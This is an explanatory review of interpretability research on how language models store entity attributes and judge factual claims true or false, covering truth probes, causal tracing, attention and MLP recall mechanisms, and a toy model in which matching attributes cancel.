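# How a language model's true-or-false judgment depends on what it has stored about the entity

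## Recalling an attribute and judging a claim

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. During training on a large amount of text, it learns to link names with properties, which researchers call attributes. For instance, it links Surat with India. Researchers divide a simple factual claim, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", into a subject (Surat), a relation (is located in) and an object (India). A model can use a stored attribute to complete a sentence about Surat, and it can also tell many true claims from false ones. Researchers have not settled whether it bases the true-or-false judgment on the stored attribute or reaches it some other way. If it does use the attribute, errors in the model's recall will also cause errors in any fact checker that relies on the model's internal state.

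Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect and alter. Most have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 such models on four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | What a model has probably stored |
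|---|---|---|
| The city of Surat is located in India. | True | The city and its country |
| The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | False | The city, with Indonesia as its country |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Fictional | The setting of a well-known television cartoon |
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Invented | Nothing about either name |

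Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, generated names like Norminsk by cutting real place names into runs of two or three letters and recombining the runs at the frequencies they have in real names. The results look like city names, but a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about them. Dies and colleagues label both the fictional and the invented claims "neither", meaning neither true nor false of the real world.

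### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "India" is usually one token, a less common name like "Surat" may take two, and the full stop is a token of its own. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which is updated by a stack of layers (32 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters). Each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

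Two kinds of component, MLP layers and attention heads, add information to the tokens' vectors. An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, and many researchers think that these layers hold much of what a model has stored. At the last token of "Surat", they can add information about the city, including its country. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head at "in" can copy information from "Surat", and a head at the full stop can copy it from both "Surat" and "India".

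In these models, the computation at each word can depend only on that word and the words before it. The model therefore retrieves the same information at "Surat" whether the sentence continues with "India" or "Peru", so it can tell a true claim from a false one only from the object onwards.

### Completing and judging

To complete "The city of Surat is located in ...", a model has to rank India above every other token in a vocabulary of many thousands. To judge whether the finished claim is true, it has to choose between two answers. The tasks overlap because a model predicts the next token at every position. When it processes the finished claim, it still produces a guess about the country at "in", even though the next word names one.

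The know-rate is the share of facts that a model completes correctly when it has to produce the object itself. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, counted a fact as known if the correct object appeared within eight tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 64 of 200 facts correctly by this measure. This is a lower bound, because a correct continuation can still count as a miss. For example, a model may correctly place Surat in "the state of Gujarat" but not reach "India" within the eight tokens.

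A model seems to need less exposure to a fact to judge it than to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested both abilities during training. The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them, and at some stages they judged well above chance while producing almost nothing correct. When the training switched to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

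Judging a claim may still depend on recall. A model's link between Surat and India might be too weak to make India the top choice from the whole vocabulary, but strong enough to favour India over the Dominican Republic. The result does show that a model can judge an object without being able to produce it. The models gave these answers after written reasoning, so the answers don't show what the hidden states contained.

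### Truth probes

A model's stated verdict is the answer it gives when someone asks it about a claim. Its internal verdict is the true-or-false signal that researchers can read from its hidden states after the claim, even when no one has asked it a question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses some prompts that contain only a claim and others that put the line "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" before the same claim.

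The tool for reading the internal verdict is a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states from claims with known labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a particularly plain one. They recorded the hidden state at the final full stop for many true and many false claims, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

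Here μ⁺ is the mean hidden state of the true claims and μ⁻ is the mean for the false ones. Their difference θ is a truth direction, meaning that the two groups separate along it in the space of hidden states. The probe gives a new claim with hidden state x the score θ · x, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and classifies the claim as true if the score exceeds a threshold.

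Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with means of (3, 1) for true claims and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). The means score 6 and 2, so a sensible threshold is 4. A new state of (2.6, 4) scores 5.2 and counts as true. Its second number, which might reflect the topic, has no effect because the mean of that number is the same for true and false claims.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe for finding a direction. It found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, while the difference of means was less accurate but still reasonable. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

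The threshold is the fragile part of a probe, and Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine where it should lie. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A hundred true and a hundred false claims make 10,000 pairs, so a probe that orders 9,600 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.5 for chance.

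The probe reads the state at the full stop rather than at "India" because at the object it would partly pick up which word was there. Vicidomini found that before the first layer has run, the AUC averaged 0.534 across six small models when claims ended in the object. It was exactly 0.5 when both claims in a pair ended in the same token, since nothing yet separated them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that nobody knows in advance whether the signal reaches the last token intact, and their probe searches the whole claim.

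*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that the direction is stronger in more capable models.

### When the two verdicts disagree

A model's stated verdict can differ from its internal one simply because the model gives the same answer to every question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.96 on types of argument absent from the probe's training.

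They then looked at the scores the model assigns to YES and NO just before it answers. The gap between the two scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information about validity had reached the output. The model still answered YES in every case because its scores were strongly biased towards YES. Shifting the decision threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. A model with this bias would accept both the Surat claim and the Palembang claim even if it scored the Surat claim higher. These tests used logical conclusions, though, and judgments of facts about entities may behave differently.

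The same account might explain part of a more alarming result. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's written answers caught only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its output. But the detection rate depends on a decision threshold, unlike the AUC, so the two figures are not enough to establish the size of that gap.

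On ordinary questions, the disagreement can nearly disappear. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes on Qwen2-7B with the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked, and found the two about equally good on three standard question sets (0.91 to 0.97 for the probes, 0.93 to 0.95 for the model's probability). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the probe scored 0.93 and the model's probability 0.48. The model assigns high probability to the misconceptions, and changing the threshold for counting a claim as true would not fix this.

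### What a good score leaves open

A probe with a high AUC can predict the labels, but it may do so from something other than truth, and the simplest alternative is the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on short runs of letters and words from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. On most datasets they did little better than chance, but on number comparisons they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success there is almost no evidence that it detects truth. Transfer between datasets is better evidence. A text classifier trained on number comparisons fell to 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the hidden-state probes reached 0.97.

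Besides differing in wording, true claims tend to be more familiar, more probable as text and more widely believed than false ones. Marks and Tegmark ruled out probability as the full explanation. LLaMA-13B's most probable continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false, and probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did poorly on several of the truth datasets. They concede that their simple, uncontroversial claims cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a difference-of-means probe also gave high scores to claims containing invented names, such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which a model should have no basis for judging.

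Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would not show that the model uses that information, because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model does later. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore expect more than accuracy from a probe. It should also work on new topics and abstain on claims that are neither true nor false, and shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction should change the model's true-or-false answers without affecting unrelated output.

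### Changing the computation

That last requirement calls for a causal intervention, in which researchers alter one part of the computation, let the rest run, and see whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark used patching, which involves running a model on two inputs and swapping a single hidden state from one run into the other. They gave LLaMA-13B the false claim that the Spanish word "uno" means "floor", followed by "This statement is:", and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the true version, "one". Swaps at the changed word and at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms, affected the model's judgment. So did swaps in layers 7 to 13 at the token that closes the claim, where they suggest the model computes and stores the truth value.

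Researchers can also block attention between tokens, for example by stopping every head at the full stop from copying anything from "Surat". If the judgment stays the same, either it did not depend on the subject or the information had already been copied to another token, perhaps "India". A harsher method, ablation, sets a component's output to zero. Removing almost any large component harms the model's performance, so an ablation result means little unless the researcher compares it with the effect of removing random components of the same size.

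Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction after false claims and measured how far the answer moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the claim like a true one. The best direction scored 0.95 in LLaMA-13B and 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, so the model responds to it. It is less clear that the direction represents only truth, because a control, the difference-of-means direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely, also had a considerable effect, scoring 0.61 and 0.68.

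### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that the model recalls Surat's country, compares it with the country in the claim, and registers a match or a mismatch. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows that a network can work this way, at least in a one-layer toy model. There, the contributions of the stated and stored attributes cancel when they agree and leave large spikes when they don't. If this comparison hypothesis is right, blocking the retrieval of Surat's country should make the judgment fail, and changing the stored country to Peru should make the model judge the India claim false. Norminsk should produce neither a match nor a mismatch, because the model has no stored country to compare with the claim.

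Alternatively, separate components may produce the verdict. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a small set of shared components in the middle and late layers of five open models that grade texts for qualities such as grammar, similarity and sentiment. Zeroing these components ruined the grading, but in four of the five models it hurt performance on tests of factual knowledge no more than zeroing random components did. If models judge factual claims in a similar way, damaging the right components should destroy the verdict on Surat but leave the model able to complete the sentence. Without the grading components, Qwen2.5-7B still judged true-or-false factual claims with 84% accuracy, compared with 81.5% before, so the components that check facts in that model seem to lie elsewhere.

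The remaining hypothesis is that the probe measures how strongly the model recalled something, or how familiar the claim is, and that this only tends to correlate with truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues for a version of this. It concludes that hidden states reflect whether a model relies on stored knowledge. Detectors therefore struggle with associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers driven by a strong learned link to the subject, and do better on unassociated hallucinations, which have no such link. The paper studies answers that a model produces, and the results might differ for claims that it only reads. If the hypothesis carries over to those claims, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should score like a truth, an obscure truth should score like a falsehood, and Bikini Bottom should score well above Norminsk.

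All three hypotheses predict a high score for the claim that Surat is in India and a low score for the claim that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. We therefore cannot distinguish between the hypotheses using ordinary true and false claims, however many we test.

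## How a subject's attributes are retrieved while a claim is being read

If a model judges "Surat is located in India" by comparing two countries, it first has to retrieve Surat's country. Most of what researchers have learned about retrieval comes from the completion of prompts such as "Surat is located in". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided the process into three steps:

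1. Subject enrichment: early and middle layers add many attributes of Surat to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Relation passage: information about the relation moves to the final token, "in".
3. Attribute extraction: attention heads at "in" take the country from the enriched vector at "Surat".

The experiments used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and about 1,200 facts for each model. They included only facts that the model completed correctly, so the account describes successful recall and may not hold for facts that a model can judge but not produce.

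### MLP layers as key-value memories

Enrichment depends on what MLP layers do to a token's vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each layer works like a memory with many entries, where each entry has a key vector k and a value vector v. For a hidden state x, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each key matches some pattern in the preceding text. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the current state fits the pattern, and the function f turns this score into a weight, typically at or near zero when the fit is poor. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula with added constants and notes that a layer typically has four times as many entries as the hidden state has numbers.

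Suppose the state at "Surat" is (2, 1) and a layer has two keys, (1, 0) and (0, −1). The scores are 2 and −1. If f replaces negative scores with zero, the layer adds twice the first value to the state and none of the second. If the first value corresponds to words about India, this shifts the state toward those words.

Geva and colleagues found entries like this in GPT-2. When the model processed the name of Bhaktisiddhanta Saraswati, an Indian religious teacher, one of the largest contributions in layer 5 favoured "Punjab", "Bihar", "Gandhi" and "Hindi". They picked these examples by hand, so it's unclear how common they are. An entry like this could apply to many Indian subjects, so a fact about one of them need not have its own entry.

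*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole pattern of weights at the subject as a single key, which the layer's second matrix converts into a single value. On this view, a fact is spread over many entries.

### Enrichment at the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues located this stage with a method called causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses much of the information about the subject. In the last run they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

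IE = P(Seattle | noise, one clean state) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together when they trace one kind of component, so the MLP result can't be attributed to a single layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example with ten layers.

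To test what the MLP layers contribute, Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. A low-layer state seems to identify the subject, and the MLP layers above it seem to add the information the model needs for the answer.

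To find out what a model's layers add to its representation of a subject, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary, as if it had come from the final layer. They took the top 50 tokens and, after removing common words, counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial token vectors had a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the information came from later processing. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token cut the rate in GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Meng and colleagues had placed this enrichment in the middle layers, and these results extended it to earlier ones.

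The attributes rate measures association, though, and a claim that links a subject to an associated word can still be false. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A model that checked only whether the object was associated with the subject would accept some false claims about Sukarno.

### Passing the relation and extracting the attribute

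The vector at "Surat" may encode a country, a state and several industries, but completing a given sentence requires only one of them. To trace how the model selects it, Geva and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to chosen words over several adjacent layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before the critical information about the subject does.

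Part of the 60% drop occurs because the subject often comes first, and these models depend heavily on the first token of any text, whatever that token is. Leaving the first token unblocked reduced the largest drop to 40%.

They then looked at what each attention layer added to the final token, and counted an extraction when the word that addition favoured most was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J, compared with 31% and 41% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention-layer rate in GPT-2 from 68% to 30%.

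The attention heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, but first in what the attention layer added. Replacing the subject's states with versions from earlier layers lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, so extraction also depends on enrichment.

Attention heads themselves seem to store some of the links. For 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked part of the subject's name to the answer. One GPT-2 head linked "Helsinki" with "Finnish" and "Auckland" with "NZ", among hundreds of other pairs. Disabling the MLP layers might therefore leave some of a model's knowledge about a subject intact.

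Newer models also seem to gather the relation from outside the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify which of five relations a text expressed, based on what each attention head added just before the object. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The probes reached 90–91% accuracy with the heads' full contributions, but only about 65% with the part that came from the subject's last token, compared with 20% for guessing. These results show where information about the relation is available, but not whether the model uses it.

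### Heads whose contributions add up

In the three-step account, the final token already has the relation when it draws on the subject, so its heads can select the right attribute. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that many heads are less selective. The study used Pythia-2.8b and 106 prompts covering ten relations, and measured how much each head directly raised the score of each possible next word. It also measured how much of that contribution came from the subject's tokens and how much came from the relation's.

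Subject heads draw mainly on the subject and extract the same kind of attribute whatever relation the prompt specifies. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as various countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both and raise the score of the correct answer more than the scores of other answers. MLP layers at the final token also raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation.

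The correct answer wins because it gets support from both sources. With invented scores, the next word after "Surat is located in the country of" might come out like this:

| Contribution | India | Gujarat | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Neither head determines the answer alone, but India has the highest total when their scores are added. Wrong candidates can still rank highly in a real model's output. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

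Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of attention head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They acknowledge that the boundary around mixed heads is somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't establish how much each mechanism matters overall.

Theory doesn't settle which method a trained model should use. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer network without MLPs in which a subject head and a relation head together produce the correct attribute. In one construction from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the subject's vector holds several answers, and each relation has its own head, which attends to the subject only when the text asks for that relation. The head for sport would therefore not add "basketball" when the text asks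 for Jordan's country. The same paper shows that an MLP can select the answer instead.

If subject heads also work this way when a model reads complete claims, one of them might extract "India" from "Surat is famous for its diamonds", even though the claim isn't about Surat's country. Finding a subject's country in the hidden states after a claim is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked the country.

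### How well the account holds in other models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main tests on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, testing each on 100 facts it had completed correctly. In the GPT models and most of the Llama models, early MLP layers at the last subject token were again the most important. In the Qwen models, and in most of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers at that token also mattered.

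One test restored a clean state at the subject but kept a chosen layer's MLP or attention output at its noisy value, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared. The layers chosen were those where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Lost with noisy attention | Lost with noisy MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

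By this measure, MLP layers matter most in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. They argue that information can bypass a single noisy attention layer, and rely instead on a harsher test in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In the Qwen models, zeroing early attention layers substantially reduced the number of words related to the subject among the model's top outputs.

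Tokenization could also explain that result. If a tokenizer splits "Surat" in two, attention has to carry information from the first piece to the second before an MLP layer there can respond to the whole name. Zeroing attention would then damage recall even if the MLP layers stored every fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) suggests this explanation for a similar early-attention effect in GPT-J. In a follow-up test on that model, attention was not an important route for recalling facts about the subject. Choe and colleagues explored tokenization as a possible cause in Qwen but left the question open.

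The model may also convert the subject into the answer at the final token. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. They found attention heads that carry "France" to the final token, where a late MLP layer turns it into "Paris". In GPT-2 small, the country's name became prominent there at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. One of the heads could also map some countries directly to their capitals, so the two routes can operate together.

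Later work supports the importance of the subject's last token, but a model could get from that token to an answer in more than one way. If it used only the route described by Lv and colleagues, Surat's country might not appear until the token "in", and a test for the country at "Surat" would miss it.

### From completion to a complete claim

The completion experiments are directly relevant to claims because all these models are decoder-only, so later words cannot change the states at earlier ones. "Surat is located in ..." and "Surat is located in India" are identical up to "in", so enrichment at "Surat" must be the same whether the model is completing the sentence or judging it.

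The same reasoning applies to the token "in". If the model extracts India there when completing the sentence, it also does so when reading the full claim, and the next word cannot undo this. It's still unclear whether the model also extracts attributes at the object or the full stop, and whether any of the extracted attributes affect its true-or-false judgment.

Heads at the full stop could copy the country that the model has already extracted at "in". Alternatively, heads at the full stop or at "India" could extract it again from "Surat". But a country isn't the expected next word after the full stop, so the heads that produce one at "in" may behave differently there. Subject heads seem most likely to keep working because they don't need a matching relation, but Chughtai and colleagues tested them only on prompts where the next word should be an attribute. Even if the country reaches the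 full stop, the model still has to compare it with the one in the claim.

Blocking attention from the full stop to "Surat" does not rule out recall, because information about the subject could reach the full stop by many other routes. A more thorough test would stop every later token from attending to the subject, starting in the earliest layers. Geva and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own method, where blocking attention in some layers does not remove information that has already moved in earlier ones.

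The argument from causal order holds only when the text before the subject is identical. The question "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" can change the state at "Surat" only if it comes before the claim. The claim's own wording also matters. In "The capital of France is Paris", the model has already read "capital" when it reaches "France", so enrichment could in principle favour information about capitals.

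A model that fails to complete a sentence correctly may still have retrieved the answer. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer lowered the correct answer's score in all the models they studied.

### When the object comes first

In "India contains the city of Surat", the country comes before the city, so the model's hidden state at "India" cannot depend on Surat, while its hidden state at "Surat" can depend on India and the relation. Completing "India contains the city of ..." is also a poor test of what a model has stored about Surat, because Mumbai and many other cities would be equally correct.

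Language models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A", a limitation known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues partly explain this with their account of recall. To produce B from A, a model must enrich its representation of A, and attention heads must extract B. Training on "A is B" strengthens these components, but not the separate ones needed to produce A from B. Models also represent a name differently when reading it than when outputting it. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect and suggestive.

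One-directional recall should harm the judgment of reversed claims less than it harms their completion, because a claim to be judged supplies both names. When the model reaches "Surat", it can recall the city's usual attributes, including India, and the stated country is already in the preceding text. It doesn't need to produce "Surat" from "India". This is an inference, as Chughtai and colleagues examined only completion.

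Geva and colleagues compared prompts where the relation came before the subject with prompts where it came after. Information about the subject reached the final token in the same range of layers in both cases. But none of those prompts contained the object, so they provide little evidence about claims in which the object comes first.

The object is also a name, and the model can retrieve information about it whether it comes before or after the subject. In "Surat is located in India", the MLP layers at "India" may add the names of Indian cities. If the model's judgment stays the same after researchers remove everything it retrieved at "Surat", the judgment may still depend on a link from India to Surat. Researchers could separate this link from the one from Surat to India by using facts that a model has learned in only one direction, testing its judgments in both word orders and blocking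 retrieval at each name in turn.

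## How comparing a recalled attribute with a stated one can produce a verdict

The recall experiments show how the name "Surat" can lead a model to India, but not why the model would also register whether a claim about Surat is true, since training only rewards it for predicting the next token. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers one explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a toy model on text in which the truth of one claim helps predict the next, and the model learned to compare each stated attribute with the one it had stored.

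### Why tracking truth improves prediction

The toy text consists of four-token sequences, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). The sequences omit the relation because there is only one. If that relation is "is located in", a sequence might read "Surat India Oslo Norway".

With probability ρ, the truth rate, the generator makes both attributes in a sequence correct. Otherwise it picks both at random from the full set of attributes, which might give "Surat Peru Oslo Kenya". A model that detects the error about Surat therefore has reason to stop expecting "Norway" after "Oslo".

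The benefit shows up in the model's loss, which in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has memorized every correct attribute and the set A of attributes is very large. If it ignores the truth of the first claim, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its average loss on y′ is then

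−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/|A|)

A model that tracks truth can predict y′ with certainty in true sequences and guess evenly in false ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|. The difference is the gain from tracking truth:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. At ρ = 1 there are no false sequences to detect, so the gain is zero.

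### Whether false claims cluster in real text

Real text creates the same incentive only if the truth of one claim helps predict the truth of nearby claims. Under what Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true claims tend to appear near other true claims, and false claims near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax may be more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

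The evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, which is described as a news corpus, where annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether the event happened. Across 2,913 articles, they labelled 71,274 mentions as either certainly true or certainly false, and 2.09% of these were certainly false. Among pairs of these mentions from the same article, 0.09% were both certainly false, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent.

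This is weak support for the hypothesis. The labels apply to events rather than claims, so an accurate sentence reporting that a strike did not take place would count as a certainly false event. Certainly false events also cluster only slightly. On these figures, if one event in an article is certainly false, another has about a 4% chance of being certainly false too. In the toy text, a false first claim makes a false second claim almost certain, so the incentive to track truth is much stronger there.

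### How a match cancels

The toy network has one attention layer and no MLP. Every token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. Each name has an input vector e and an output vector u, and each token position has a vector p. All of these vectors are fixed and at right angles to one another. The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector.

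Training changes only W. In a run with 20 subjects, 20 attributes and a truth rate of 0.8, W developed a regular structure:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y, and all four coefficients are positive. When the model reads "Surat", the β₁ term recalls the correct attribute by adding India's output vector, and the α₁ term subtracts Surat's. When the model reads "India", the other two terms add Surat's output vector and subtract India's. W also acts on the position vectors, in a way that doesn't depend on the names.

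Any token that attends to both x and y receives the sum of the two results, scaled by the averaging:

ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y

For "Surat India", the two e terms both concern Surat and the two u terms both concern India, so they work against each other. For "Surat Peru", with Lima as the city linked to Peru, the four terms concern Surat, Lima, India and Peru, and nothing cancels. The squared lengths of ζ are

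True: (α₂ − α₁)² + (β₁ − β₂)²

False: α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂²

The squared length of ζ is larger for the false claim by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is always positive. If all four coefficients are 1, ζ is zero for the true claim. For the false claim, it is −e_Surat + e_Lima + u_India − u_Peru, which has a squared length of 4.

Subtracting an attribute that has just appeared seems useful even if no text is false. At "Oslo" in "Surat India Oslo", the average still includes the India that the model retrieved at "Surat", which would raise India's score as the next word when the correct answer is Norway. Subtracting India when it appears prevents this. The comparison might therefore begin as a by-product of removing an answer that the text has already used. The paper's analysis of training fits this reading. In a simplified version of the model, three large training steps, two on predicting y and one on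 predicting y′, produce the structure of W even when ρ = 1.

In the toy world, each country has exactly one city, whereas real countries have many. Suppose instead that India were linked to 100 cities, and that reading "India" recalled the average of their vectors. By the same arithmetic, the India terms would still cancel, but the Surat terms would hardly cancel at all. The squared length of ζ would be about 1 for a true claim and about 3 for a false one. This calculation is not in the paper, but it suggests that the comparison can work even when a country has many cities.

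### From a difference in length to a truth direction

A truth probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, and no such sum can directly detect whether the stated attribute matches the recalled one. Consider two true claims, "Surat India" and "Lima Peru", and the two false claims made by swapping the countries. Before normalization, each claim's state is the sum of a vector that depends on the subject and a vector that depends on the country. The two true states therefore add up to the same vector as the two false states. The probe's scores for the two pairs also have the same total, so it cannot place both true claims above a threshold and both false claims below it.

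Normalization solves this problem by dividing a vector by its length. At the token y, the average covers two tokens, so the state before normalization is

e_y + p₂ + ½ζ

when the position terms cancel. With all coefficients at 1, its squared length is 2 for a true claim and 3 for a false one. (The paper's own formula gives 6 for the false claim, because it drops the ½ when it computes the length. This affects the size of the gap but not the conclusion.) The entry for p₂ is 1 in both cases before normalization. Afterwards it is 1/√2, or 0.71, for the true claim and 1/√3, or 0.58, for the false one. A linear probe that reads only this entry can separate them with a threshold of 0.64.

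In this example, the truth direction is the vector for a token's position, which does not encode Surat, India or truth. After normalization, the size of the state's component along this direction reflects how much of the state has cancelled, so the same direction works for every subject.

The model also uses this difference at the next subject. Normalization shrinks a longer vector more, so the attribute that the model has just recalled contributes less and the prediction is less confident. Suppose a toy model has 20 subjects, 20 attributes and coefficients that are all 3. Ignoring the position terms, it would give "Norway" a probability of 94% after "Surat India Oslo", but only 35% after "Surat Peru Oslo". In the second case "India" would also get 35%, because nothing has cancelled it. The paper proves that such a tie always occurs after a false claim in a model with this structure.

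### A subject with no stored attribute

The paper does not analyse subjects that the model has learned nothing about, but its equations allow an inference. Take an obscure town that really is in India, and assume that W returns nothing for its name. India and Peru keep their links to other places. Then

ζ = e_g⁻¹(y) − u_y

with coefficients of 1, and its squared length is 2 whichever country the claim names. If W still subtracted the town's own vector, the squared length would be 3, again for every country. Either way, the length no longer depends on whether the claim is true.

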